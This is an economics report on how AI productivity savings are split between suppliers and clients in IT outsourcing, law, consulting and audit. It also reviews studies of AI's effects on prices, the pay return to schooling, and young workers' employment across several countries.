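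Suppose a client pays a supplier $60,000 a year for each of 100 engineers who maintain its software, and each engineer costs the supplier $48,000. AI then lets 80 engineers do the same work. The table leaves out the cost of the AI system.

| What happens | Engineers | Client pays | Supplier's cost | Profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | $6.0m | $4.8m | $1.2m | 20% |
| Supplier bills for 80 engineers | 80 | $4.8m | $3.84m | $0.96m | 20% |
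| Price falls by a fifth, but nobody leaves the payroll | 100 | $4.8m | $4.8m | 0 | 0% |
| Supplier does 25% more work for the same price | 100 | $6.0m | $4.8m | $1.2m | 20% |
| Price stays fixed and supplier keeps the saving | 80 | $6.0m | $3.84m | $2.16m | 36% |

If the supplier bills for fewer people, its margin stays the same but its profit falls by a fifth, unless it finds other work for the 20 engineers. If it cuts the price and keeps paying people it no longer needs, the profit disappears. *IT services growth to stay range-bound at 3 per cent*, the news agency ANI's summary of a report by the broker Kotak, makes the same distinction. Kotak also expects suppliers that offer extra work at the old price to earn lower margins, which would happen if the extra work took more time than AI had saved.

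### What executives mean by AI deflation

Executives call the revenue they lose in this way "AI deflation". Published estimates differ partly because they cover different things.

| Source | Fall per year | What it covers | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCLTech | 3–5% | Services that AI disrupts | Management estimate |
| HCLTech | 2–3% | HCLTech's whole range of services | Management estimate |
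| Kotak | 3.5% | Prices across the industry | Broker's forecast |
| ICICI Direct | 2–3% | Revenue from traditional IT services | Broker's forecast |

Both HCLTech figures come from its chief executive, C. Vijayakumar. In *HCL Technologies Limited Q4 & Annual FY'26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), he estimated that AI could disrupt about 40 percent of the industry, including software support, routine computer operations and customer support. He expected this part to shrink by 3 to 5 percent a year for a few years, and HCLTech to lose 2 to 3 percent a year given its mix of services. PTI's *Indian IT faces AI reset*, which also carries the ICICI Direct forecast, reported the 2 to 3 percent as the decline in traditional segments only, but in the call transcript it covers everything HCLTech sells.

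It is unclear whether the 3 to 5 percent applies to the whole industry or only to the exposed services. Later in the call Vijayakumar said it reflected the industry's mix of services, and Kotak treats it as an industry-wide figure. If it applies only to the exposed 40 percent of the industry, the industry as a whole loses 1.2 to 2 percent a year. On the same reading, HCLTech would lose 2 to 3 percent if about three-fifths of its business were in those services.

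One analyst suggested that these numbers were nothing new, since clients had always received price cuts of 10 to 15 percent over the life of a renewed contract, or roughly 3 to 5 percent a year. Vijayakumar replied that the AI effect came on top of the usual cuts, and that very little of it had reached the company's reported results by March 2026. HCLTech's figures are therefore also forecasts, though they come from people who can see the contracts.

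He also said that a deal once worth $100 million might now bring in about $80 million. This 20 percent drop is compatible with a loss of 2 to 3 percent a year because contracts run for several years and prices change mainly at renewal. If a fifth of the contracts come up each year and renew 20 percent cheaper, revenue from the exposed services falls by 4 percent a year. With three-fifths of the business exposed, the company loses 2.4 percent of its total revenue a year. The decline would last for about five years, until every contract had a new price, and longer if AI kept improving. Deccan Chronicle reports that contracts are also getting shorter, which would bring the losses forward.

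Vijayakumar expects growth elsewhere to more than make up for the shrinking services. He says another 55 percent of the industry, including cybersecurity and data work, can grow by about 10 percent a year. He says the remaining 5 percent, new AI services, is growing by 30 percent a year and could exceed a fifth of the market in five years. At that rate, however, it would reach only about 13 percent. His rates for the three groups would make the whole industry grow by more than 5 percent in the first year, but ICRA forecast only 3 to 4 percent for Indian firms in the year to March 2027, and HCLTech itself forecast only 1 to 4 percent.

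HCLTech signed new contracts worth $9.3 billion in the year to March 2026, the same as the year before. If prices were 20 percent lower, it had to win 25 percent more work to reach that total. This would imply a price elasticity of demand of about 1, at which clients buy more but spend the same. But some of the new work was building AI data centres, which is not a cheaper version of something clients already bought, and HCLTech may have taken other contracts from rivals, so the elasticity for ordinary software maintenance is probably lower.

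### Prices at Infosys

In April 2026 an HSBC analyst asked Infosys why higher productivity should hurt its profit margin. According to the company's transcript (Infosys 2026), the chief financial officer, Jayesh Sanghrajka, answered that the market was competitive and "the productivity will get passed back to the client largely". A company gains little by telling its investors that customers will get most of the benefit of AI, so the statement is fairly credible, though it also helps excuse a flat margin. Infosys doesn't publish an estimate of the revenue it loses this way.

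Infosys' *Q1 FY27 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), a July transcript, adds that clients ask for AI savings whenever a contract comes up for renewal and sometimes mid-contract. Average prices were still rising, but by less than the company had expected. Kashish quotes Sanghrajka as saying that most of the previous year's growth had come from prices, because AI projects sold for more.

Average prices can rise while existing work gets cheaper, as on freelance platforms when simple jobs disappear. AI projects made up 5.5 percent of Infosys's revenue in the last quarter of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 their share was 10.5 percent (EconoTimes, *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth*, 2026). In that quarter AI revenue grew by 29 percent and total revenue by 1.2 percent, so other revenue must have shrunk by about 1.3 percent in three months, or roughly 5 percent a year.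 Some of this shift may only be relabelling, since a client can replace a maintenance contract with an AI project.

### Growth, staff and margins

Revenue at TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech was 1 to 3 percent higher in April to June 2026 than a year earlier, according to Deccan Chronicle. Revenue grew by 16 percent at Persistent Systems and by a third at Coforge, two smaller rivals that had both grown at double-digit rates for at least eight quarters.

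Clients used to choose the largest firms partly because a big project needed thousands of engineers, and AI has weakened the advantage of size. Persistent's chief executive told Reuters that clients were demanding the same work for 25 to 30 percent less, but that AI was also helping his firm win larger contracts. If saving labour also means a firm no longer needs to be big, more firms can compete for each contract, and clients get a larger share of the saving.

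The giants' weak growth has other causes too. In October Infosys cut its revenue growth forecast for the year to March 2027 to 1–2 percent. EconoTimes' *Infosys Cuts FY27 Revenue Growth Forecast to 1%-2% as Pricing Pressure Persists* (2026) attributes the cut to weak volumes as well as clients' demands for savings. In July the company had expected recent acquisitions to add about 1.7 percentage points, so its existing business may not grow at all. But it had also expected to lose more than a point of growth from one European manufacturer and up to another point from moving work from clients' offices to cheaper locations. Sanghrajka said the contracts Infosys had declined with the manufacturer had nothing to do with AI.

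The table shows how the four firms did between July and September 2026. They define AI revenue differently, so the last column can't be used to rank them.

| | Revenue growth on the previous quarter | Change in staff | AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCLTech | 2.3% | +6,450 | $219 million |
| Infosys | 1.2% | +4,480 | 10.5% of revenue |
| TCS | 0.5% | +4,258 | Over 10% of revenue |
| Wipro | 0% | −6,716 | – |

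These increases in staff are weaker evidence of demand than they look. In Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026), Ramkumar Ramamoorthy of the advisory firm Catalincs points out that new graduates usually start work in the second half of the calendar year. At HCLTech, 6,136 of the recruits were new graduates. Infosys's headcount had fallen by about 2,500 in the previous quarter, excluding acquisitions.

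Over a longer period, revenue has grown faster than staff. Deccan Herald reports that HCLTech had 227,181 employees in March 2026, only 3,761 more than a year earlier. Vijayakumar said in 2025 that the company had grown by 4 to 5 percent in the previous couple of years without adding staff. He also said it could not easily find new roles for everyone whose work AI and other automation had taken over. Kashish calculates that Coforge's revenue rose by about 30 percent in the year to March 2026 while its spending on employees rose by about 20 percent, which reduced labour's share of its revenue by about 8 percent.

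TCS is the only Indian IT company to have announced mass layoffs in this period, cutting more than 12,000 jobs in 2025. V. Balakrishnan, a former finance chief of Infosys, expects the big firms to stop hiring large numbers of entry-level engineers because AI can do basic coding. Infosys still plans to recruit 20,000 graduates a year.

Profit margins are the best available evidence of who received the saving. In the worked example, a supplier that kept the whole saving raised its margin from 20 to 36 percent. If it did so on a fifth of its contracts, its overall margin would rise by about three points. Suppliers' margins have not risen by nearly that much. Infosys expects a margin of 20 to 22 percent for the year to March 2027, and earned 21.1 percent from April to June. IANS's *HCLTech Q2 profit rises 21 pc to Rs 5,132 crore* (2026) reports that HCLTech's margin was 18.2 percent from July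 to September, up 0.7 points over the year.

Even these margins were helped by the weak rupee, because the firms earn dollars and euros but pay most of their staff in rupees. The rupee's fall added 0.7 percentage points to Infosys's margin from April to June, and without it the margin would have dropped by about half a point. The weaker rupee also inflates revenue growth. Reuters' *India’s Infosys lowers annual revenue growth forecast* (2026) puts Infosys's growth for July to September at 10.7 percent in rupees, but it was only 1.5 percent without exchange-rate changes.

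The firms also spent some of their savings on AI training and sales staff, which reduces the margin now but may pay off later. Clients therefore probably got most, but not all, of the saving on existing work. Investors seem to expect the owners to gain little. The ten companies in India's main index of IT shares lost $73 billion in market value between the start of the year and August.

### From hours to outcomes

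With hourly billing, the client gets the saving as soon as the supplier works fewer hours, but the supplier has no reason to hurry. With a fixed price, the supplier has a reason to work faster because it keeps the saving until the contract ends. With outcome-based pricing, the client pays for a result, such as each invoice processed or each dollar of cost removed, however long the work takes.

Very large time savings make hourly billing almost impossible to sustain. Infosys says that one health care company took six to eight days to check whether patients were eligible for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, and that AI agents cut this to about four minutes. Much of the original time was probably waiting, but a supplier paid by the hour would still have had very little to bill.

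Deccan Chronicle describes several newer arrangements. About 80 percent of TCS's contracts for running clients' finance, human resources and similar departments now depend on measured results, and a person familiar with the business said the share had doubled since late 2023. In February 2026 Cognizant, a US competitor with much of its staff in India, agreed with Daimler Truck to split the savings from AI, according to people who know the terms. Two people familiar with a 2025 contract said the German utility E.ON would pay HCLTech nothing in the first year, and that later payments would depend on efficiency gains and other results.

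In the worked example, AI saves $960,000 a year. If the two sides share this equally, the client pays $5.52 million and the supplier's margin rises to about 30 percent. At renewal, however, a rival can offer the same service for $4.8 million and still earn 20 percent. Who gets the saving therefore depends on the pricing method for the first few years and on competition after that.

Fixed and outcome-based prices also make the supplier bear the risk that AI saves less than it hoped. Tech Mahindra's chief executive, Mohit Joshi, said some rivals were assuming productivity gains of 70 to 80 percent over five to seven years and guaranteeing prices on that basis, although chip costs were rising. The firm that most overestimates the savings can offer the lowest price, so it is likely to win the contract and lose money on it. The client then gains more than AI actually saves. HCLTech said it had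 declined deals that would have added at least $1 billion to its new contracts, and Infosys has also turned down some deals.

Joshi has also proposed pricing work in what he calls service tokens. A client would buy a defined piece of work, such as one step in paying its bills, at a price that varied with the mix of people and software used to do it. This would make the charges easier to understand but also make suppliers easier to compare, which tends to push prices down.

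The old pricing model is disappearing slowly. In 2025 Sanghrajka did not think the whole model would change within a year or so, and expected new pricing methods to emerge over a longer period.

### Law firms' fees

The largest US law firms also bill by the hour, and their rates have gone up. In 2026 they charged an average of $798 an hour for associates, the employed lawyers who are not partners, according to data from the legal technology company Persuit reported in Human Resources Director's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay* (2026). Associates' rates had risen by 33 percent since 2023 and partners' by 29 percent, far more than consumer prices. Persuit sells software to companies that buy legal services, so it has an interest in clients worrying about fees, but the increase is too large to be just a matter of presentation.

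A higher hourly rate doesn't always mean a higher bill. If AI cut the hours on a case by a quarter, a rate 33 percent higher would leave the bill unchanged. In a February 2026 survey by LexisNexis, which sells AI tools to lawyers, more than half of the lawyers using AI said they were producing work such as research and document review faster, but this doesn't show how many hours their firms billed. Hourly fees have clearly risen, but it is uncertain how the cost of a typical case has changed.

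Partners earn much of their income from the work of associates:

profit per partner from associates = associates per partner × (hours billed × hourly rate − yearly cost of an associate)

Suppose a firm has four associates for each partner. Each associate bills 1,800 hours a year at $800 an hour and costs the firm $700,000 in pay and overheads. The four bring in $5.76 million and cost $2.8 million, so the partner earns $2.96 million from them.

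| Case | Associates | Fees | Cost | Partner's profit from associates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4 | $5.76m | $2.8m | $2.96m |
| AI cuts billed hours by a quarter, all associates stay | 4 | $4.32m | $2.8m | $1.52m |
| AI cuts billed hours by a quarter, one associate leaves | 3 | $4.32m | $2.1m | $2.22m |
| Firm switches to fixed fees at the old total | 3 | $5.76m | $2.1m | $3.66m |

When the work takes a quarter fewer hours, the partner's profit from the four associates falls by about half if they all stay and by a quarter if one leaves. The firm can avoid the loss by raising its hourly rate by a third or by charging a fixed fee based on the old number of hours. AI therefore threatens partners' profits only if clients insist on paying less for each piece of work.

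In late summer 2026 several Wall Street banks began pressing law firms to share their savings from AI, according to Financial Times reporting summarised by Human Resources Director. Morgan Stanley and Citigroup told large law firms they intended to introduce new payment arrangements. Goldman Sachs asked firms how much time AI was saving them and expected a share of the savings. Adam Meshel, Citigroup's global head of legal, said that if AI had reduced the hours on a transaction, the bank expected its cost to "come down significantly". Citigroup has started asking firms to bid for work and to explain their AI savings in their bids. Morgan Stanley plans to put most of its outside legal work up for competitive bidding by the end of 2026, with alternatives to hourly billing such as fixed fees.

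The bidding probably matters more than the fixed fees. A fixed fee alone rewards the law firm for working faster, as in the last row of the table, but competing bids from firms with similar AI systems should push the fee down towards the new cost.

The banks' demands are not yet evidence that fees are falling. Gretta Rusanow, who advises law firms at Citigroup, said that firms had not yet formally moved away from hourly billing, though she thought they probably would. She expects fixed fees for routine work and hourly billing for complex work. This could lower the price of routine work while raising the average hourly rate, since the hours still billed would be for complex work.

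### Consulting and audit

Consulting firms face similar demands. The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026) describes companies pressing Accenture and the Big Four accounting and consulting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) for savings. *Big Four business models face moment of reckoning with rise of AI*, an opinion article, reports that clients have begun to ask why lower costs don't appear on their invoices.

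In Axios' *AI and Trump put consulting firms under pressure* (2025), consultants said that firms were already moving from hourly fees to fees for a whole project. The industry analyst Tom Rodenhauser argued in the same article that AI makes consulting more efficient without creating demand for more of it, so the firms would eventually run out of work. In the terms used for cotton and cloth, he thinks demand is inelastic. His forecast leaves out the income that consultants earn by helping clients adopt AI, though companies can set up AI more easily than most earlier business software, and some turn to AI companies for help instead.

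Consultants also find it hard to show what their work is worth. City AM's *Cuts, struggles and breakups* cites research by Source Global Research in which only 49 percent of clients thought consulting projects were worth more than their fees. Rodenhauser says that clients want higher revenue, higher profits or lower costs, but that consultants can measure only the cost savings. Outcome-based prices are therefore easiest to agree on for cost-cutting work. They are much harder to agree on for advice about whether to enter a new market, because nobody knows what would have happened without the advice.

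City AM's *PwC consulting overhaul reveals AI reckoning for the Big Four* reports that PwC is preparing a plan to standardise its consulting worldwide after a fall in consulting fees. The fall is in the division's total fees, so PwC may have lost work, cut prices or both.

The Big Four are also selling more managed services, in which they run part of a client's back office under a multi-year contract. Bloomberg Government's *Big Four Firms Embrace AI to Revamp Corporate Service Offerings* (2026) reports that some firms aim to get a fifth of their consulting revenue from such work within a few years. Long contracts give them steadier income and let them keep part of any saving until renewal. But clients can compare standard services and back-office contracts more easily, and this work brings the Big Four into closer competition with the Indian outsourcers.

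### Why some clients get more of the saving

Clients can compare software support more easily than legal advice. They can measure how many faults a supplier fixes and how quickly. Mphasis, another Indian IT firm, says that clients now often ask competing suppliers to demonstrate their AI systems in a live test instead of describing them in a proposal. By contrast, a company that loses a lawsuit may never know whether a better law firm would have won it. Clients who cannot judge quality directly often treat a high price or a famous name as a sign of it, so an unknown firm gains little by being cheaper.

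The number of rivals also matters. Kotak notes that all the large Indian firms now bid for the same deals on the same assumptions about productivity. Mid-sized firms, cloud companies and AI developers with their own engineers now compete with them too. For a large merger, a bank may consider only a few law firms, and some of them cannot act because they already represent the other side. Audit has even fewer sellers. The Big Four audit most large listed companies, and independence rules stop an auditor from selling many other services to the same client, which can rule out one or two of the four.

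Law firms' clients also have more to lose from a mistake. Suppose a company pays $2 million for legal work on a $2 billion merger. A firm that charges 30 percent less would save it $600,000, or 0.03 percent of the deal's value. If the cheaper firm raised the risk of losing that value by three chances in ten thousand, the expected loss would cancel the saving. A fault in routine software usually costs much less, and the supplier can correct it. Clients also want someone to hold responsible when things go wrong, which gives established law firms and auditors an advantage over a newcomer with the same AI system.

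The big outsourcers' reputations used to protect them too, but rested partly on the size of their workforce, which AI has made less important. A law firm's reputation rests more on its past cases and its partners, which a competitor cannot get from an AI developer. Consultants also have reputations, but companies can cancel a consulting project in a bad year, while they must still complete legally required audits and respond to lawsuits.

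Licensing keeps some competitors out of law and auditing. Almost all US states allow only lawyers to own law firms, so an AI developer cannot open one and undercut the others, and only licensed auditors can sign off a listed company's accounts. Software maintenance and business advice require no licence. Even in law, a bank can employ its own licensed lawyers instead of hiring an outside firm, and the more contracts each of them can review with AI, the less outside work the bank needs to buy at $798 an hour.

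## Prices, pay and hiring in the industries that use AI most

The evidence on software, law and consulting covers only a few trades, and much of it comes from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Official statistics and payroll records cover almost every industry, so economists have begun to use them to compare prices, pay and hiring in industries that use AI heavily and industries that use it little. They disagree most about prices.

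### Slower price growth in unusual years

In *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, Highfill and Samuels (2026), two economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, divided 61 private industries by how much AI their firms reported using in a Census Bureau survey. The top quarter, which came to 11 industries, formed the AI-intensive group. The economists measured how much each group's price growth changed from 1997–2021, when they assume AI use was insignificant, to 2022–23. The prices are those that producers charge, including to other businesses, and each industry counts equally regardless of size.

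| Average price growth per year | 1997–2021 | 2022–23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 AI-intensive industries | 1.2% | 2.3% | +1.1 points |
| 50 other industries | 2.2% | 5.6% | +3.4 points |
| Difference in the change | | | −2.3 points |

The last row gives the main result, which the Bureau's summary rounds to about 2 percent a year. Prices in the AI-intensive industries rose faster than before, but they accelerated much less than prices elsewhere.

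Highfill and Samuels also divided price growth into its sources:

growth in an industry's price = contributions of the prices of labour, capital, energy, materials and services − productivity growth

Labour costs added 1.1 points a year less to prices in the AI-intensive industries than in other industries, and materials added 0.2 points less. Highfill and Samuels stress these two savings. But capital added about 1.0 point more, although that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no difference, and services added 0.2 points more. Together, the inputs account for less than 0.2 points of the 2.3-point difference in annual price growth. Productivity, meaning output per unit of all inputs combined, accounts for the rest. About two-fifths of the productivity difference arose because measured productivity fell in the other industries, and AI use in the AI-intensive industries can hardly explain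 that fall.

If these estimates are right, buyers did not gain from the lower labour costs, because the return to capital rose by nearly as much. The cost shares seem consistent with this. Labour's share of the value of output fell by 1.1 points a year relative to other industries, for workers both with and without degrees, while capital's share rose by 0.8 points and that of materials by 0.5. However, labour's average share in 2022–23 was 1.2 points below its 1997–2021 average in the AI-intensive industries and 1.1 points below in the others, so the fall in those two years may have reversed a temporary rise just before them.

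The study cannot show that AI slowed price growth, mainly because of the years it compares. ChatGPT came out near the end of the first of the two "after" years. Inflation that year was the highest in decades and hit energy, materials and food hardest. Mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants are among the sectors that use the least AI, so an inflation surge would have produced a gap in the same direction even if nobody had used AI.

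Highfill and Samuels also ranked industries by AI use in 2018 instead of 2022 and found a similar gap of 2.4 points, which they consider broadly consistent with the main result. But firms using AI in 2018 did not have today's chatbots, so the similarity may instead mean that these industries differ from the rest for reasons unrelated to generative AI. Highfill and Samuels make no claim about cause. They suggest, for example, that firms might temporarily underpay workers to cover the cost of AI, which would lower labour costs without saving any labour.

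### A study that finds faster price growth

The economist Salem Abo-Zaid reaches the opposite conclusion in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation* (2026), estimating that AI added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US inflation. He built a quarterly index of AI activity from investment, the stock of equipment and software, data-centre construction and AI patents, and measured how closely inflation followed changes in the index.

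The result depends heavily on what goes into the index. With patents alone, AI's contribution is zero. Without data centres it is below 0.1 points, and with only the stock of equipment and software it is more than one point. The investment part counts all spending on computers, software and research, most of which had little to do with AI for much of the period since 2007. Companies also invest more when the economy is booming, which is when prices tend to rise faster. Abo-Zaid describes the figures as associations, not effects.

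His second test is closer to the Bureau's. He scored 380 detailed industries by how much their jobs in 2019 relied on creative thinking and on finding, processing and analysing information. He compared producer prices in the top fifth with those in the bottom fifth, before and after the last quarter of 2022. After he allowed for energy prices, suppliers' prices and each industry's earlier trend, prices in the highly exposed industries rose 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points a year faster, depending on the method. He thinks firms were passing on the cost of software, retraining and reorganisation.

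When Abo-Zaid scored industries by their jobs in 2007, the difference grew to between 1.4 and 2.2 points. He argues that the older data give a cleaner measure because AI had not yet changed anyone's work. But an industry's jobs in 2007 should be a worse guide to how much it could use ChatGPT, so the difference should have shrunk if AI were the cause. The increase suggests that the score also reflects something lasting about these industries, such as their reliance on highly paid staff.

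### European producer prices

Evidence from Europe is closer to the Bureau's result. *AI and Inflation* (Swedroe, 2026) summarises a 2025 article by Jakub Borowski, Jarko Fidrmuc and Krystian Jaworski, who compared industries in 24 EU countries by the share of firms using AI in 2024. Where that share was 10 percentage points higher, producer-price inflation was 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points lower on average. The link was stronger in services than in manufacturing.

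Researchers found no reduction in inflation where only a few firms used AI. This fits the economics of pass-through, since a firm has little reason to cut its price when its rivals lack the same tool.

Unless the method fully removes other differences between countries, however, the comparison attributes their effects on prices to AI. Fewer than 5 percent of firms use AI in some service industries in eastern Europe, compared with more than 40 percent in some advanced manufacturing industries in the west and north. Prices in eastern Europe also rose faster after 2021 for reasons such as energy costs and wage growth. Philip Lane, a member of the European Central Bank's Executive Board, still describes AI's effect on euro area inflation as limited and uncertain (Lane, in *AI and the euro area economy*).

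### Why the price studies disagree

| | Highfill and Samuels | Abo-Zaid | Borowski, Fidrmuc and Jaworski |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of AI | Use that firms report | Tasks in each industry's jobs in 2019 | Share of firms using AI in 2024 |
| Comparison | 2022–23 with 1997–2021 | After late 2022 with earlier years | Industries in 24 countries |
| Price growth where AI measure is high | 2.3 points a year lower | 0.7–1.1 points a year higher | 0.3–0.6 points lower per 10 points of AI use |

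The two American studies treat the inflation surge of 2021–22 differently, and this alone could produce opposite results. Suppose AI has no effect on prices, and prices in every industry normally rise by 2 percent a year. In 2022 they rise by 8 percent in industries that use little AI and by 4 percent in those that use a lot, because the industries that use little AI use more fuel and materials. In 2023 both rates return to 2 percent.

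A study that counts 2022 and 2023 as the AI years finds that prices grew by an average of 5 percent in the industries that use AI less and 3 percent in those that use it more, so AI seems to lower inflation by 2 percentage points. A study that counts 2022 as the last year before AI finds that inflation then fell by 6 points in the industries that use AI less and by only 2 in those that use it more, so AI seems to raise inflation by 4 points.

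Highfill and Samuels count all of 2022 as an AI year. Abo-Zaid's largest estimate uses the six quarters before the last quarter of 2022 as its starting point, almost exactly the period of the surge. His other two estimates use a much longer history, and his adjustments for energy and suppliers' prices should remove part of the problem. The surge therefore probably doesn't explain his whole result.

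The studies also differ in that Abo-Zaid's score measures which industries could use AI, while the other two use reports of which industries do. An industry that could use AI but mostly does not will have few savings to pass on.

His national estimate includes the cost of building AI as well as the effect of using it. Data centres raise demand for chips, electricity and construction workers, which can push up prices across the economy even while AI makes a market report cheaper to write. Both effects may be real, but neither study measures them separately.

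### What firms expect to charge

Surveys of firms indicate more directly who keeps the savings, though they only measure what managers expect. According to *The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), Italian firms that adopted AI became more productive and more profitable, and expected to raise their prices by less than other firms did, so their customers could expect a modest gain. Total employment did not change detectably, but firms employed more office staff and fewer manual workers.

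In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, reported by Genre and Parpais, French firms expected larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderate fall in employment, but no significant fall in their selling prices. This is compatible with the Italian answers, since the Italian firms expected smaller price increases, not lower prices. Rivals with the same AI tools may force firms to cut prices more than they expect, as cotton spinners discovered when Arkwright's patent lapsed.

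### Smaller gaps between workers using the same tool

Studies of individual workers give the clearest support for the claim that AI makes skills interchangeable. Abo-Zaid cites two of the best known, Noy and Zhang (2023) and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025). In both, people with access to a language model worked faster and produced better results, and those who had previously performed worst gained the most.

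If AI helps a strong employee in a support centre resolve 11 customer problems a day instead of ten, and a weak one resolve nine instead of six, the strong employee's lead shrinks from 67 percent to 22 percent. The employer then has less reason to pay the strong employee much more, and can choose from a larger pool of applicants. In Autor and Thompson's terms, AI has taken over part of the difficult work, so more people can do the job.

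These studies compare how much workers produce, but a smaller gap in output does not guarantee a smaller gap in pay, which also depends on how many workers of each kind employers want to hire. If an experienced worker with AI can also do the work beginners used to do, a firm may not hire beginners, however much AI would have helped them.

### The falling return to schooling

Since 2022 the pay advantage of education has shrunk in the American jobs most exposed to AI. In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026) used US survey data on pay from 2018 to June 2026 to estimate the return to schooling, the percentage by which pay rises with each extra year of education. They compared occupations in the top quarter of an index of AI exposure with those in the bottom quarter, before and after the release of ChatGPT.

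Before ChatGPT, a year of schooling raised pay in the exposed occupations by about 7.5 percent. This return has since fallen by 0.55 percentage points, or about a fourteenth, relative to less exposed occupations. For someone with four more years of education than a colleague, the expected pay advantage drops from about 35 percent to about 32 percent.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues explain this by distinguishing codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach, from knowledge that people gain only through practice. Schooling mostly provides the first, and so does AI. In their model, what a worker has learned and what AI supplies go into a single pool:

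return to a year of schooling = increase in the worker's codified knowledge × weight of codified knowledge in output × worker's share of the pool

Suppose one worker has ten units of codified knowledge and a better-educated one has twelve, a lead of 20 percent. If AI gives each of them another 20 units, the lead shrinks to 7 percent, or 32 units against 30. The educated worker knows as much as before, and her pay may rise, but her employer has less reason to pay her more than her colleague. The actual change so far is much smaller. If the weight of codified knowledge stays constant, the measured fall implies that AI supplies only about 7 percent of the pool.

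The evidence on timing is fairly good. The return to schooling in exposed jobs was not falling relative to other jobs before ChatGPT, and the result barely changes when Levy Yeyati and colleagues leave out the technology sector or allow each occupation its own earlier pay pattern. A false starting date at the beginning of the pandemic produces no effect. But they compare groups of occupations rather than people with and without AI, so another change that began in late 2022 and hit the same occupations could have contributed. Changes in who holds these jobs could also affect the result, since the survey leaves out graduates whom nobody hired.

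The return to an extra year of experience has also changed in exposed jobs. It is 0.26 points higher than before for someone about three years out of education, unchanged at 15 years, and 0.12 points lower at 25 years. Levy Yeyati and colleagues think AI has made knowledge abundant and so raised the value of the judgement needed to use it, which workers gain through practice. They also think some long-serving workers have habits that suit older technology.

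They describe this as a shift in favour of people early in their careers, but it does not help beginners, because when each early year adds more to pay, people with a few years' experience pull further ahead of those with none. Added together, the estimates imply that the pay gap between a complete beginner and someone with 18 years' experience widened by about 3 percent. The studies of individual workers would suggest the opposite, but a wider gap makes more sense if employers now want fewer beginners.

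### Young workers in the United States

Payroll records suggest that they do. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from ADP, which runs payroll for many American firms, to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms until June 2026. They ranked the employees' occupations by AI exposure.

The study found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent after November 2022, and by 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (89 rather than 110 for every 100 employed in 2022). About half of this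 gap comes from growth in the other jobs. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

Firms mostly cut back on hiring young people rather than dismissing more of them. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do a task for them. Employment is flat or rising, especially among experienced workers, in occupations where people use AI mainly to help with a task. Base pay has changed little. This is consistent with the fall in the return to schooling, because the changes in the returns to schooling and experience are small and mostly move pay between people in the same occupation.

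Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the shortfall. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom in technology hiring are other possible causes, but the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and occupations with many programmers, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. Still, AI may not be the only cause, because some of the gap opened before ChatGPT's release, and it shrinks when they compare young people in occupations with similar levels of education. That shrinkage could mean that graduates were struggling for another reason, or that AI hurts graduates because it supplies the knowledge they gained at university.

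The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the paper, trace the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration. Their estimates that allow for changes in each firm's total hiring have the same direction but now depend more on the exact method. The 19 percent figure is therefore best read as how far the two groups have diverged at one set of mostly larger firms.

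### Other countries

The general job market for young people began deteriorating before the rise of chatbots, according to OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026), which finds no evidence that AI is responsible. In a slowdown, employers cut back first on people with little experience or temporary contracts. To attribute a fall in hiring to AI, a study therefore has to show that young people did worse in jobs exposed to AI than in other jobs.

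Coface, a credit insurer, reports that in France since late 2023, job losses in industries exposed to AI, such as information technology, publishing and management consulting, have fallen mainly on people aged 15 to 29. Output in these industries kept growing, so weak demand is not an obvious explanation. The French Treasury also sees an apparent slowdown in young people's employment, but warns that companies sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

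Swedish evidence separates the effect of AI from that of the economy more clearly. Researchers at Örebro University and the institute Ratio attribute the general fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy. But employment in jobs that use AI fell among young people and rose among older people, and the researchers think generative AI is partly responsible.

In Canada, by contrast, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI is behind the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Norway should be one of the first places to show an effect, since 35 percent of its workers used generative AI at work in 2025, against 15 percent in the EU. Yet researchers using three different methods found no evidence that AI had made young workers there particularly vulnerable (Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young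 job seekers yet* (2026)).

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found no effect on earnings or recorded hours in Denmark two years after ChatGPT's release, either for individual workers or for whole workplaces. Its estimates rule out any effect larger than 2 percent. But it also found that employers had reorganised tasks and created new ones, such as overseeing AI output. People who used chatbots were moving into better-paid occupations, though too few had moved to raise average earnings.

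The Danish and American results conflict less than they appear to. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 work 8 percent of the hours at a typical workplace. If their hours fell by 19 percent and nobody else's changed, the workplace's total hours would fall by 1.5 percent, which is too little for the Danish study to rule out. The Danish data also end about 18 months before the American data, and the American gap widened in the meantime. A study of current employees can easily miss harm to people who were never hired, just as unemployment figures would have missed much of what hand spinners lost.

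The Norwegian result is harder to reconcile with the American one, because it concerns young workers in a country that uses AI heavily. Norway's stronger job protection doesn't explain it, since firms that find it harder to dismiss workers can still hire fewer. The American gap may partly reflect something other than AI, such as the technology industry's hiring spree during the pandemic and later cuts, which affected other industries' demand for similar graduates.

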